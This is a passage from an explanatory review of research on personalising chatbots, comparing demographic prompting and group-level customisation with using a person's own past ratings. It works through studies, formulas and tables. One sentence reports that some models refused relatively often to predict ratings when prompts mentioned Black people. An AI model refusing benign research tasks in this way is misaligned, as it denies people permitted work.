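| Toxic comments (Kumar and colleagues) | 70.5% | 70.7% (0.003) | 74.8% (0.060) | 76.3% (0.079) |
| Chatbot conversations (DICES) | 71.8% | 71.6% (0.002) | 75.7% (0.074) | 77.0% (0.105) |
| Moral judgments (ValuePrism) | 59.2% | Not recorded | 77.3% (0.286) | 77.9% (0.305) |
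| British political opinions (Habermas) | 24.8% | 25.3% (0.016) | 25.8% (0.022) | 27.9% (0.042) |
| Choices between chatbot answers (PRISM) | 56.6% | 58.6% (0.005) | 60.4% (0.020) | 58.0% (0.009) |

The profiles come from Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best of the three models tested for writing them. The last column uses up to 32 past ratings for the opinion survey, the toxic comments and the moral judgments, up to 16 for DICES and up to 8 for the two smallest datasets. Those two have fewer than 10,000 ratings each, and Sorensen and colleagues draw their main conclusions from the other four.

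The second row largely settles the dispute over the toxicity data. Fleisig and colleagues gave their model similar facts about raters from the same dataset and cut its error by 22%. In Sorensen's test on new raters, 18 facts about each rater raised accuracy only from 70.5% to 70.7%. The comparison isn't exact, because Sorensen's team used a subset of 864 raters, only half of them for training, and reduced the five-point scale to two categories. With more raters, a model might find some of the 14% that the regression found. But Fleisig's gain probably came mostly from the model recognising individual raters, since the gain is so much smaller when the raters are new.

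Demographics predict strongly only in the opinion survey, where they include politics. Ideology alone provided 0.091 nats and party 0.069, compared with 0.004 for race and 0.002 each for gender and education. Together, the facts the researchers grouped under identity rather than values provided 0.015 nats, about a tenth of what the past answers did.

On the toxicity data, a single past rating from a person improved prediction by 0.016 nats, five times as much as all the demographic facts did. On DICES, a single past rating improved it by 0.025 nats, about 12 times as much as the demographic facts. In the opinion survey, a single answer improved it by 0.023 nats, more than the identity facts did, but it took between 8 and 16 answers to predict better than the full set of attributes, including politics.

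### What a profile keeps

On the three large datasets of human judgments, value profiles kept 71% to 76% of the usable information in the ratings from which the model wrote them. They kept 94% on the fourth large dataset, ValuePrism, where the researchers treated each value, right or duty as a separate rater. Judgments that follow from a single stated value are easier to summarize than a person's.

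In return for this loss, users get a profile they can read and correct. To check that the profiles mean what they appear to mean, the researchers gave Gemini two profiles and the two sets of predictions made from them, and asked it to match them. It did so correctly 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing.

A profile's usefulness depends on the model that writes it. On DICES, profiles written by two smaller models were worse than no information, with usable information of −0.015 and −0.038 nats. Adding demographics to the Gemini profiles raised usable information from 0.117 to 0.158 nats in the opinion survey but did not help on DICES or the toxicity data.

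A person's record could also include their own description of their values, for example from an interview, as Sorensen and colleagues suggest. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then gave a language model each transcript and had it answer surveys as that person. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, the model matched people's answers 85% as well as they matched their own answers two weeks later. The figure was 71% when the model was given only each person's age, gender, race and ideology. Many survey questions have an answer that most people give, which any model can guess, so the 14-point gap is a better measure of the interviews' value than either figure alone.

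### Groups by values and groups by demographics

Writing a profile for each person can intrude on privacy, so Sorensen's team also tested whether a few shared profiles would be enough. They drew 100 profiles at random and had the model estimate how well each one predicted each training rater's ratings. They then searched for the two, four or eight profiles that together fit the raters best, assigning each rater to the best-fitting one. They assigned new raters the same way, using each person's past ratings.

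The table gives usable information in nats for these clusters and for the best single demographic attribute in each dataset.

| Dataset | Best attribute | 2 clusters | 4 clusters | 8 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion survey | 0.091 (ideology) | 0.088 | 0.109 | 0.121 |
| Toxic comments | 0.010 (importance of religion) | −0.004 | 0.029 | 0.036 |
| DICES | 0.002 (country) | 0.064 | 0.093 | 0.098 |

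In the opinion survey, the two clusters largely reproduced the political divide. One consisted almost entirely of self-described conservatives, although the method had no access to anyone's politics. On DICES, the four clusters had nearly the same mix of ages, genders, ethnicities, education levels and countries, and they predicted nearly as well as the full record of past ratings. Clustering worked less well on the toxic-comment data, where even eight clusters kept less than half the usable information.

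The comparison favours the clusters in one respect, because a developer can assign someone to a cluster only after seeing some of their ratings, but can get a user's country from a sign-up form. The clusters therefore don't help on a user's first visit. They do show that a simple way of grouping people need not be demographic, and that the right grouping differs from one task to another.

The DICES clusters also differ mainly in how readily their members call something toxic. This tendency helps predict safety labels but not choices between two answers.

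### Choices between chatbot answers

PRISM is the only one of the six datasets in which people chose between chatbot answers, and its results are inconclusive. The accuracies in the table range only from 56.6% to 60.4%, with margins of error of about two percentage points. A profile can't contain more information than the choices the model wrote it from, yet here the profile scored higher. This suggests noise, or a model with too little training data to use the raw choices well.

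Several features of the test make prediction hard. The researchers paired each person's favourite opening answer with the runner-up, so many of the choices were close. Each participant contributed about six choices, and the model received two to four of them before predicting the rest. The choices it received came from the person's other conversations, whatever their topics, and a preference between two answers about elections may reveal little about which of two answers about grief the person would prefer.

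The invented dataset shows why a short record should help less in predicting choices than scores. Its 20 past ratings explained 44 units of variance by revealing how lenient a person is, which doesn't help predict a choice between two answers. A record can help predict choices only by revealing lasting tastes, and for that it must include items that resemble the new one. Group labels have the same limitation. PRISM therefore gives no good reason to prefer demographics to a personal record, but the strong results for records on toxicity and safety labels don't show how well a few past choices would predict which reply Beatriz wants.

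## What happens when a model is told a person's demographic profile

The models in the previous section learned from thousands of human ratings. A developer without ratings can instead use demographic prompting, which means describing the user to an ordinary language model and asking it to answer as that person would. This costs little, requires no additional training, and relies on what the model learned about groups of people from its training text. Orlikowski and colleagues place it within a wider effort to use language models instead of people in surveys and experiments. Some researchers in this area report success, while others warn that the models caricature the groups they imitate.

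### From a profile to a score

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested the method on 23 open-weight models. They used 43,402 ratings of how intimate tweets are, how offensive Reddit comments are and how polite emails are, all from data Orlikowski and colleagues assembled.

1. The prompt opens with a profile, such as "In terms of race or ethnicity, you are White."
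2. It then gives the question, the text and five lettered answers, from "not offensive at all" to "very offensive", and stops where the letter belongs.
3. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The researchers take the probabilities of the five letters and rescale them to add up to 1, which gives a predicted distribution of answers.
4. They compare this distribution with the ratings that real people who fit the profile gave the same text.
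5. They repeat the comparison without the profile. The difference between the two results is the effect of the profile.

A researcher who wants to predict one person would instead take the most probable letter and compare it with that person's rating.

For step 4, the researchers use the earth mover's distance. It treats the two distributions as piles of earth on the five answers and measures the least work that turns one into the other. Moving a tenth of the earth by one answer counts as 0.1. For ordered answers, the distance is the sum of the gaps between running totals:

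distance = |P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + |P₃ − Q₃| + |P₄ − Q₄|

P₁ is the model's probability for the lowest answer, P₂ is its combined probability for the lowest two, and so on. The Qs are the same totals for the human raters. The largest possible distance is 4, so the match score, 1 − distance/4, runs from 0 to 1.

Occhipinti and colleagues compared a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's predictions with the ratings that four men and four women gave to a comment attacking laws that tell women what to do with their bodies.

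| Source of the ratings | 1 (not offensive) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (very offensive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four men | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Model with a man's profile | 12% | 46% | 28% | 13% | 1% |
| Four women | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Model with a woman's profile | 84% | 13% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Model without a profile | 0% | 7% | 40% | 52% | 1% |

The men's running totals are 0, 0.50, 1 and 1, and the model's are 0.12, 0.58, 0.86 and 0.99. The gaps add up to 0.35, so the match score is 0.91. For the women, the gaps add up to 1.30 and the score is 0.67.

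Without a profile, the model scored 0.76 against the men and 0.64 against the women, so both profiles improved the match. But with the woman's profile, the model predicted that the women would nearly all agree, when their answers covered the whole scale. This mismatch would not show in the averages, since the men and the women both averaged 2.5.

### Little to predict, or a wrong picture

When a profile doesn't improve a model's predictions, the attribute may be uninformative or the model may be using it incorrectly. If women and men rate a set of emails alike, even a perfect model would gain nothing from knowing a rater's gender. If they rate the emails differently and the model still gains nothing, it misrepresents the preferences of women, men or both. The prompting results look the same in both cases, so a researcher needs human ratings to tell them apart. These show how much the attribute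 could improve predictions and how far each group's ratings are from the overall average. The researcher can then check whether the profile shifts the model's predictions by the same amount.

Hu and Collier estimated how much the attributes could contribute by fitting their regression to 600 ratings from each of four datasets. They also had six large models, including GPT-4 and versions of Llama 2, predict each rating with and without the rater's attributes. The last two columns show the change when the prompt included the attributes, with the six models' predictions pooled.

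| What raters judged | R² of the attributes in the sample | Change in the models' R² | Change in average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of tweets | 0.03 | +0.06 | −0.14 |
| Toxicity of posts | 0.20 | −0.01 | −0.22 |
| Irony of replies | 0.09 | +0.01 | Not reported |
| Politeness of emails | 0.03 | −0.02 | −0.05 |

The gains were small and did not track how much of the variation in ratings the attributes could explain. The models' R² measures whether they give higher ratings where people do, so it ignores a tendency to rate everything too high, which the average error includes. For the toxic posts, the average error fell by 0.22 points but R² didn't rise. This suggests that the profiles mostly moved the models' ratings toward the usual human level and did little to help them distinguish between raters.

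In an extreme case, adding profiles raised the R² of the base version of Llama 2 on the tweets from 0.17 to 0.40. The attributes explain only about 0.03 of the variance, so most of the gain must have come from something other than information about the rater. GPT-4, the most accurate model overall, did slightly worse on the tweets with profiles (0.53) than without them (0.56).

The models predicted people's answers better when people's attributes explained more of the variance in those answers. Hu and Collier took 21 questions from an American election survey, paired each with two sets of attributes, and compared the models' predictions with a regression fitted to people's real answers. The best 70-billion-parameter model, a version of Tulu 2, captured 81% of the variance that the regression explained, even though the prompts contained none of the respondents' answers to these questions.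 If the regression explained half the variance in answers to a question, for example, the model would explain about 40%. But no model beat the regression, and when the regression explained less than 10% of the variance, the models often explained almost none. In most datasets of text ratings, attributes explain less than 10%.

### How the models picture each group

Occhipinti and colleagues looked for inaccuracies in how models represent demographic groups, starting with the ratings the models gave without a profile. They tested 11 base models, which have only learned to continue text, and 12 instruction-tuned models, which were also trained to follow requests, as chatbots are. All the base models and most of the instruction-tuned ones matched White raters better than Black or Asian raters, and every model matched college-educated raters best. Among instruction-tuned models, the average gap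 between White and Black raters was 0.047, equivalent to moving about a fifth of the probability by one answer.

Part of this gap arises because many texts had only one Black or Asian rater, and a single rating is harder to match than a spread of several. When the researchers kept one random rating per group for each text, the gaps shrank, but every instruction-tuned model still matched White raters better. *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun, Choi and colleagues, 2023) also found that nine models matched White raters more closely than Black or Asian ones. However, the two studies use the same politeness and offensiveness ratings, so they are not independent.

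Adding a profile improved the match for 10 of the 11 base models, by 0.014 on average. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, the match improved for five, worsened for five and stayed the same for two. The average effect on these models was close to zero, but it differed by group. The match improved for White raters, men, and people with a high-school education or a college degree, and worsened for Black raters, Asian raters, women and people with graduate degrees. Occhipinti and colleagues describe this as moving the models toward majority groups and away from minority groups, although that description fits people with graduate degrees poorly.

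The harm was mostly in the offensiveness ratings, where giving the model a profile lowered the match between its ratings and the group's by 0.074 for Black raters and 0.087 for Black women. A drop of 0.074 is like moving 30% of the probability one answer option further from the group's answers. On politeness, a profile did not lower the match for any minority group.

The researchers then compared the actual gap between each group's average and the overall average with how far the profile moved the instruction-tuned models. The table converts their figures to points on the five-point scale.

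| Ratings and profile | Real difference | Shift in the models | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, woman | +0.01 | +0.16 | Invented a difference |
| Offensiveness, Black | +0.21 | +0.32 | Exaggerated a real difference |
| Politeness, Asian | −0.11 | +0.12 | Moved in the wrong direction |
| Politeness, Black | +0.11 | +0.01 | Missed most of a real difference |
| Intimacy, Black | +0.19 | +0.12 | Moved the right way, but too little |

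The table shows both causes of failure. Women's offensiveness ratings are almost the same as everyone else's, so a profile had nothing to add, and the 0.16-point shift reflects a stereotype. Black raters find the comments somewhat more offensive on average, so their profile is informative, but the models exaggerated the difference.

Demographic profiles changed the models' ratings, but the direction of the change had no reliable link to the group. Profiles usually raised the instruction-tuned models' offensiveness ratings, and the more they raised them, the worse the ratings matched human ones (r = −0.93). Without a profile, the models rated politeness at about 2.5 points, below the human average of 3.3, so profiles that raised these ratings improved the match. But only 5 of the 11 profiles moved politeness ratings in the direction of the group's real difference.

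Occhipinti and colleagues suspect that instruction-tuning causes the uneven effects, because profiles helped base models with every group. The pattern also held when the prompt was reworded as an interview in which the rater states their own demographics. In that format, profiles made the instruction-tuned models worse for all 16 groups. The evidence covers only English texts and American raters.

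Sun and colleagues used more direct prompts, such as one asking how offensive a White person would find a text. Naming the ethnic group helped GPT-3.5 predict Asian raters' offensiveness ratings but increased the errors of both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Black raters' politeness ratings. Some models also refused to answer relatively often, especially when the prompt mentioned Black people.

Larger models don't seem to benefit more from profiles. Among the instruction-tuned models that Occhipinti and colleagues tested, larger ones matched raters better overall, but across all 23 models size had almost no relationship with the gain from a profile (r = 0.016). Mehrotra and colleagues tested how well newer models, including GPT-5.2, estimate each age group's average ratings. For offensiveness, GPT-5.2's intervals contained the real group average 12% of the time without a profile and 13% with one, when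 the rate should have been about 90%. With profiles, its estimate for people aged 50 and over was off by 28 percentage points. Correcting the model with a small sample of human ratings, including about 26 from that age group, cut the error to 5 points.

### Changes that have nothing to do with the person

Giving a model a person's profile often changes its answers, but this is weak evidence that the model uses the profile well. In *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023) gave profiles to 17 models and measured how often the predicted label changed across seven datasets of toxicity, hate speech, stance and sentiment. Profiles changed more than 80% of a model's predictions in the most extreme case. But paraphrasing the instruction with the profile unchanged also changed up to 35% of predictions, and the choice of model affected the labels more than the profile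 did.

For five of the datasets, the researchers didn't know the raters' demographics, so they used profiles of raters from another dataset. Accuracy still improved on some of these. InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, labelled 76% of a set of news comments correctly without profiles and 79% with them. The people profiled hadn't rated those comments, so the gain can't come from matching raters to their groups. It may come from combining answers, since the researchers used five profiles for each comment and took a majority vote.

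On the two datasets with real profiles, giving the two best models a rater's profile raised their accuracy in predicting that rater's label by 1 to 4 percentage points, but they were still wrong more than half the time. Hu and Collier, by contrast, found that rewording and reordering the profiles hardly affected their models' performance. Both findings can be right, because many individual predictions can change while the share of correct ones stays the same.

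A placebo test can show whether a model is responding to the meaning of a cue. *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?* (2024) compared culturally sensitive cues with cues that should not matter, on both culturally sensitive questions and supposedly neutral ones, such as those in a standard test of academic knowledge. Llama 3, Mistral and GPT-3.5 changed their answers significantly in all conditions, and only GPT-4 did not. If any cue changes a model's answers to neutral questions, a change in its answers to cultural questions doesn't show that it knows anything about the culture.

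### How the prompt signals identity

A deployed chatbot may learn who a user is from a name, a way of writing or past conversations, and it may respond differently to each. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested this with 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, salary or legal advice. They signalled that an American user was Black or White, male or female, in four ways:

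- a note giving the user's first name, such as Tyrone
- a question written in African American English instead of standard American English (for race only)
- a history of earlier conversations by a real user from the group
- a note stating the user's race or gender

For each question, one study measured how much the signal changed the answers of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 compared with no signal. It then correlated the changes across questions.

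The changes in the model's answers correlated at about 0.98 between Black and White users when the type of signal was the same, but at only about 0.66 between different types of signal for the same group. So a note with a typically Black name changed the answers in almost the same way as a note with a typically White name, and in a noticeably different way from a stretch of conversation by a Black user. Explicit labels separated the groups somewhat more, with a correlation of 0.89 between Black and White users. Dialect had the least in common with the other signals, with a correlation of about 0.49.

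The models can treat the two groups differently despite the 0.98 correlation, because correlation ignores a constant gap, and some signals did produce a gap in average outcomes. GPT-5.2 was more likely to tell Black users that the law was on their side with some signals, and less likely with others. The researchers chose questions whose right answer does not depend on race or gender, so a small difference between groups is a good result on these questions. They did not test questions on which groups may want different answers. If the pattern holds for religion, Ana's reply might depend more on how the chatbot learned that she is Catholic, such as from a stored note or an earlier chat about Easter, than on whether she is Catholic or secular.

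### Matching a group and predicting a member

The best evidence for demographic prompting comes from a different task, predicting how a whole population divides over a question. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a four-step method that uses no survey answers.

1. A language model picks the attributes that seem relevant to the question. Age and gender always count, and religion, ethnicity and education may be added.
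2. The method combines these into groups, using public statistics for the country, and drops implausible combinations.
3. A model writes a short persona for each group, then several different perspectives that people in the group might hold.
4. A model predicts a distribution of answers from each perspective. The method averages these within each group, then across groups.

Wu and colleagues tested it on 28,763 question-country pairs, drawn from 2,088 survey questions and 131 countries. With four models, the distance between the predicted and real distributions was 8.4% to 26.4% smaller than for Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that averages the predictions of models trained on the writing of different communities. Real respondents' answers were available for 79% of the groups, so they could check that the group predictions were also good, and that errors were not merely cancelling out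 in the national average.

The most important step on these questions is writing several perspectives per group. With only one per group, the distance for groups rose from 0.27 to 0.38. The Llama model above made the mistake of treating the woman's group as having one view, and the method does better by assuming that members disagree. Removing the demographic information while keeping several perspectives usually made predictions worse too, so the profiles also helped.

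The estimates for individual groups still appear to be rough. Giving every group equal weight worked slightly better than weighting groups by their estimated share of the population, but population weights would work better if the group estimates and the shares were accurate. Wu and colleagues found that errors tended to be larger for groups with more weight.

Beck and colleagues gave models several demographic profiles for each text and checked whether their answers diverged on the texts on which human raters had disagreed. The best model identified these texts fairly well, with an average F1 score of 0.62. Such a model could help a developer find prompts for which a single default answer will displease many people, but it would not show who those people are.

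Knowing how a group's answers are distributed isn't enough to reliably predict one person's answer. In 57% of the country-question pairs that Wu and colleagues studied, no answer had more than 60% support. In those pairs, someone who knew the exact distribution and always guessed the most popular answer would be wrong about at least 40% of people.

The two goals can conflict. Suppose a model matched the distribution of the four women's ratings of the Reddit comment exactly, with half its probability on 1, a quarter on 3 and a quarter on 5. Its match score would be 1, the maximum. If it then drew a rating at random from that distribution for each woman, it would be off by 1.75 points on average. A model that gave every woman a 3 would be off by only 1.5 points, but its match score would be 0.63.

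## Whether customizing by group can stand in for customizing to a person

Asking a language model to imitate a person's demographic profile does little to predict that person's ratings, and their own past ratings predict them much better. But a developer has the profile at sign-up and needs time to collect the ratings. Whether customizing a chatbot by group can replace customizing it to each person depends partly on how long that takes.

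### How many ratings match a label

Suppose people score answers, and a researcher subtracts each answer's average score and scales the remaining variance to 1. P is the share of that variance that comes from lasting differences in how high or low people score, whether or not the rest of their group shares them. G is the part of P that the group label accounts for. The remaining 1 − P comes from chance and from people's reactions to particular answers.

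The label explains G of the variance in a person's next rating. The value of n past ratings follows from the formula used earlier for leniency, which can be derived in four steps:

1. A rating consists of the stable part and the rest, with variances P and 1 − P.
2. Averaging n ratings leaves the stable part unchanged and divides the variance of the rest by n, so the average has a variance of P + (1 − P)/n.
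3. The average and the next rating have only the stable part in common, so their covariance is P.
4. Explained variance is the squared covariance divided by both variances, and the next rating's variance is 1:

explained variance = P² / (P + (1 − P)/n)

If P is 30%, one past rating explains 9% of the variance in the next, which beats a label that explains 5%. If P is 10%, one rating explains only 1%, and the developer needs nine to reach 5%. In general, the record draws level with the label when

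n = G(1 − P) / (P(P − G))

The table gives the number of ratings a developer needs to match or beat the label.

| Stable differences between people (P) | Label explains 2% | Label explains 5% | Label explains 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 9 | Never |
| 20% | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 30% | 1 | 1 | 2 |

"Never" appears where the label accounts for all the stable differences, so the record can only approach it.

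The calculation overstates how well a group label predicts a person's preferences because it assumes that the developer knows each group's average exactly, which takes many raters per group. It also overstates how well a person's past ratings predict them, because it assumes that a person's tendency applies equally to every answer and stays the same over time. If Beatriz is strict only about religious replies, her ratings of answers about football don't help predict how she will rate religious ones. And if she rates nine answers in one sitting, a bad mood affects all nine and can be mistaken for a lasting preference.

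For safety labels, P seems to be large. In Homan and colleagues' estimates, differences in raters' strictness account for about 40% of the variance that the conversations don't explain. This fits the earlier result, from the same dataset, that one of a rater's past judgments improved predictions far more than all the demographic facts did.

PRISM gives some idea of how much disagreement over chatbot answers comes from imprecise use of the rating slider. Kirk and colleagues found 40 cases in which two or more participants scored the same answer to the same prompt, and the highest and lowest scores were 35 points apart on average. Three people who asked whether God exists and got the answer "yes" gave it 71, 17 and 17. In 44 other cases, one participant received identical answers from different models, and the scores differed by only 6 points on average. But participants saw the identical answers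 together, so this comparison misses day-to-day changes, and many of the prompts were greetings. It also can't show whether the 35-point gap reflects differences in general leniency or in reactions to the particular answer, and a few past ratings would reveal only the leniency.

P is harder to estimate when users choose between two answers, because a user's leniency applies to both answers and cancels out. P then reflects a lasting preference for one kind of answer, and a past choice is informative only if it included an answer of that kind. In the sets that Zhang and colleagues generated, only 15% of comparisons include a traditional answer. If that is true of a user's comparisons and P is 10%, the developer needs about 60 choices to collect nine useful ones, so a demographic label could predict better than the user's past choices for months.

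### The label as a starting guess

A developer can also use both, starting from the group's average and moving toward the person's own as ratings accumulate:

estimate = w × person's average + (1 − w) × group's average

w = (P − G) / (P − G + (1 − P)/n)

The weight w is 0 before the first rating and approaches 1 as the number of ratings, n, grows. It rises faster when members of a group differ more from one another and when single ratings are less noisy. The combined estimate explains G + (P − G)² / (P − G + (1 − P)/n) of the variance. The table applies this formula to a label that explains 5% of the variance.

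| Past ratings | Record alone, P = 30% | Record and label, P = 30% | Record alone, P = 10% | Record and label, P = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5.0% | 0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 9.0% | 11.6% | 1.0% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 20.5% | 21.0% | 3.6% | 6.1% |
| 10 | 24.3% | 24.5% | 5.3% | 6.8% |
| 20 | 26.9% | 26.9% | 6.9% | 7.6% |

If P is 30%, the demographic label adds almost nothing after five ratings. If P is 10%, it's still useful after 20, though neither the label nor the ratings predict much.

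In the invented ratings, Catholics score the religious reply 10 points above the general average, but Beatriz scored it 17 points below. With P at 30% and G at 5%, her one rating gets a weight of 0.26, and the estimate falls from +10 to +3. If she rates a second religious reply just as low, the estimate turns negative, at −1, and after five such ratings it is −7.

### The user with no history

The case for customizing by group is strongest for new users, because they have not yet rated any replies. Suppose a demographic label splits users into two equal groups and explains 5% of the variance in their choices between a religious and a secular reply. About 61% of one group then prefers the religious reply, and about 61% of the other prefers the secular one. Giving each group its preferred reply suits about 61% of new users, compared with 50% if everyone gets the same reply.

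Some users will never rate enough answers to show what they prefer. Someone who rates one answer in 50 would have to read 450 answers to give nine ratings, and many people will stop using the chatbot long before that.

The label loses much of this advantage if the developer can ask a question at sign-up, such as whether the user welcomes religious content. The answer works like a first rating, and it reports the user's own preference, which her group only partly shares. The opening message may help too. If a user writes that she has been praying for her mother, that is better evidence of this preference than her entry under "religion".

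### What marketers learned from purchase histories

Marketers have long faced the same choice between demographics and personal records. *The Value of Purchase History Data in Target Marketing* (Rossi, McCulloch and Allenby, 1996) examined the common assumption that demographic information identifies segments of similar consumers. It modelled a company that tailors coupons to households using different amounts of information, and compared the revenue with that from a blanket strategy of giving every household the same coupon. Observing a single purchase increased net revenue from couponing by 50% over the blanket strategy. Even a rather short purchase history produced a gain 2.5 times as large as the blanket strategy's.

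Smith, Seiler and Aggarwal (2021), in *Optimal Price Targeting*, revisited the question using households' mayonnaise purchases, with more demographic variables and more flexible models. Purchase histories greatly improved profits, while demographics had only a small effect. The best model, which used purchase histories, earned 16.7% more than the blanket coupon would have, but several machine-learning models that used demographics alone earned less. Smith and colleagues say this confirms the 1996 paper's finding that demographics add little.

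They estimated these profits from past sales. For each pricing policy, they counted only the shopping trips on which a household saw the price the policy would have set, and gave a trip more weight if that price was rare. A chatbot developer that sometimes varies answers at random could use its logs to test versions customized by group in the same way.

The models that predicted purchases best were not the most profitable, and the correlation between predictive accuracy and profit was close to zero. Similarly, a chatbot developer could make the mistake of adopting a demographic label because it slightly improves predictions of ratings, without checking whether it leads to better answers.

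The precedent from household purchases probably overstates how quickly a chatbot user's past choices would predict their preferences better than their demographic group does. Households choose among the same few brands of mayonnaise again and again, so the last purchase is almost the same choice as the next one. People seldom ask a chatbot the same question twice. The comparison fits best for preferences that come up in nearly every conversation, such as length, tone and format.

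### Who chooses the default

If a developer offers only one default model, the group composition of the raters still matters because their ratings determine that default. Kirk and colleagues simulated this choice with PRISM's American and British samples. They let groups choose among the 21 existing models, which approximates the ideal experiment of training a separate model on each group's feedback.

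1. They drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people at random from the whole national sample, or 100 people from only the men, the white participants or those aged 45 and over.
2. These people's average scores decided which model everyone would get.
3. The researchers then measured how well that model suited the whole sample, and separately how well it suited people who were not men, not white or under 45. They used both its average score and how often people scored it highest when it was one of the models they saw.
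4. They repeated the draws many times and compared the distributions of outcomes.

Smaller samples were more likely to choose a model that suited people poorly. Outcomes for the American population were worse when only men chose than when a representative sample of 100 people did. People outside the group that chose tended to be worse off.

A hundred white people seemed to choose a better model for the whole American sample than a representative hundred did, but non-white participants were worse off. To take an invented example of how this can happen, if 70% of a population gains 2 points from a change of model and 30% loses 3, the average rises by half a point. A developer who looked only at the average would make the change without seeing that it left 30% of people worse off.

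In the American sample, the best model had a 45% chance of getting the highest score when it appeared with three others, compared with 25% for a model no better than its rivals. Its chance could only be lower against all 20 rivals at once. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model will satisfy everyone. But differences in taste between people explain only part of the remaining 55%. The same person may prefer one model for recipes and another for politics, and the choice between close answers depends a lot on chance. Models from the same family also sometimes wrote identical answers, and the researchers broke ties at random. The result is therefore evidence that a single default has limits, but not that versions for groups would do better.

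The experiment has other limits. National samples balanced on a few attributes are small and may be unusual in other ways. Groups may also choose different models because they talk about different things. The British results were similar, as were the results when the researchers estimated missing scores.

### Models trained on one group's ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) came closer to the ideal experiment by fine-tuning models on different groups' feedback. They presented the study, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, and each rated five answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. Many of the answers were offensive because they came from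 a model without safety training, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as a believer in patriarchy or as an empathetic person.

Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages come from an ordinal regression, so they are probably changes in the odds of a higher rating. If half of women rate an answer above some point on the toxicity scale, then 18% lower odds would put about 45% of men above it. With equal numbers of men and women, that gap would explain about 0.25% of the variance in whether a rating falls above that point.

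People in the same group also disagreed a good deal. Chance-corrected agreement on toxicity was 0.38 both among women and among men. The other groups ranged from 0.33 for conservatives to 0.44 for Black participants.

Ali and colleagues then trained seven small and medium-sized models separately on equal amounts of feedback from paired groups. Most of the training used direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the answers people preferred without training a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini scored the results. The table compares the effect of whose feedback the models learned from with the effects of three technical decisions.

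| Comparison | Quality measured | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Women's against men's feedback | Toxicity | 0.035 |
| Five-point against yes-or-no scale | Toxicity | 0.044 |
| Every rating kept against majority vote | Toxicity | 0.084 |
| DPO against GRPO | Toxicity | 0.139 |
| White against Black participants' feedback | Emotional awareness | 0.046 |
| Liberals' against conservatives' feedback | Emotional awareness | 0.049 |
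| DPO against GRPO | Emotional awareness | 0.055 |

(GRPO is a rival method in which a model writes several answers and learns from how each scores relative to the others. The "group" in its full name is a group of answers, not of people.)

All three group effects were statistically significant, so whose feedback a model learns from affects its behaviour. But for toxicity, replacing women's ratings with men's made less difference than replacing a five-point scale with a yes-or-no question. Replacing all the ratings with a majority vote made more than twice as much difference. The majority vote may have done worse partly because it left fewer ratings to train on, but averaging the ratings for each answer worked nearly as well as keeping them all, so the lost detail probably matters too.

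The group effects may also be less general than they look. All seven models learned from the same raters, only 138 of whom were Black, so agreement among the models doesn't rule out that these raters were unusual. The emotional awareness ratings also depend on the judge, GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human experts 85% of the time. Earlier tests found that language models match white raters better than Black ones, and a judge with that bias would favour the model trained on white participants' feedback.

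The experiment also didn't test whether women preferred the model trained on women's ratings, and a lower toxicity score from GPT-4o-mini doesn't show that they would. The study shows that developers can build group versions, but showing that the groups are better off with them would require members of each group to choose between the two models without knowing which is which.

### Communities as a middle level

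Lin and Wei (2026), in *CommunityBench*, make the most explicit argument for groups as a "middle ground" between a universal default and costly personal models. They argue that people form clusters whose members hold similar values, and that pooling a cluster's noisy behaviour gives a developer a usable signal.

Their benchmark covers 6,919 discussion forums on Reddit. In one of its four tasks, a model reads a description of a forum and predicts which of about four comments its members liked best. The best of 17 models was right 40% of the time. Accuracy was lower in the forums with the fewest subscribers. Customizing by group should help these forums most, because a universal default neglects their members' norms.

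The communities were also less united than the argument assumes. The votes on each set of comments had an average entropy of 1.54 bits, compared with 2 bits if the four comments had been equally popular. This figure is approximate because Reddit publishes only the difference between upvotes and downvotes, and Lin and Wei had to estimate the rest. People join these communities because they share an interest, so demographic groups, which people don't join for that reason, are unlikely to be more united.

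Lin and Wei also trained a model on the communities' preferences and found that it predicted individuals' survey answers better than an "individual" approach. But that approach gave an ordinary model each person's demographic profile, so it was itself a form of group customization. The result shows that training on community preferences works better than demographic prompting, a weak baseline, but not that those preferences can replace a person's own record.

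A developer can also customize to a person without the expense of training a separate model for every user, by giving one shared model a short record or a written value profile of the user, as Sorensen and colleagues did. This weakens the cost argument for customizing by group.

### Arguments for group versions, and replies

Some norms belong to communities rather than individuals, such as how to address an elder or what to write to a bereaved family. A chatbot that knows these norms serves users better, and it couldn't learn them all from one user's ratings. But which norms apply usually depends on the request. A Catholic user may want a religious condolence letter for her devout aunt and a secular reply about her own grief. A developer can teach every version of the model what Catholic families expect without assuming that every Catholic user wants it for herself.

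Customizing by group also protects minorities from being outvoted. If 80% of users prefer one answer and a group that makes up the other 20% mostly prefers another, recruiting more raters from that group won't produce a single default that suits both, but a separate version for the group would give most of its members the answer they prefer. This works only if most of the group prefers a different answer, and members who disagree with that majority would still be outvoted.

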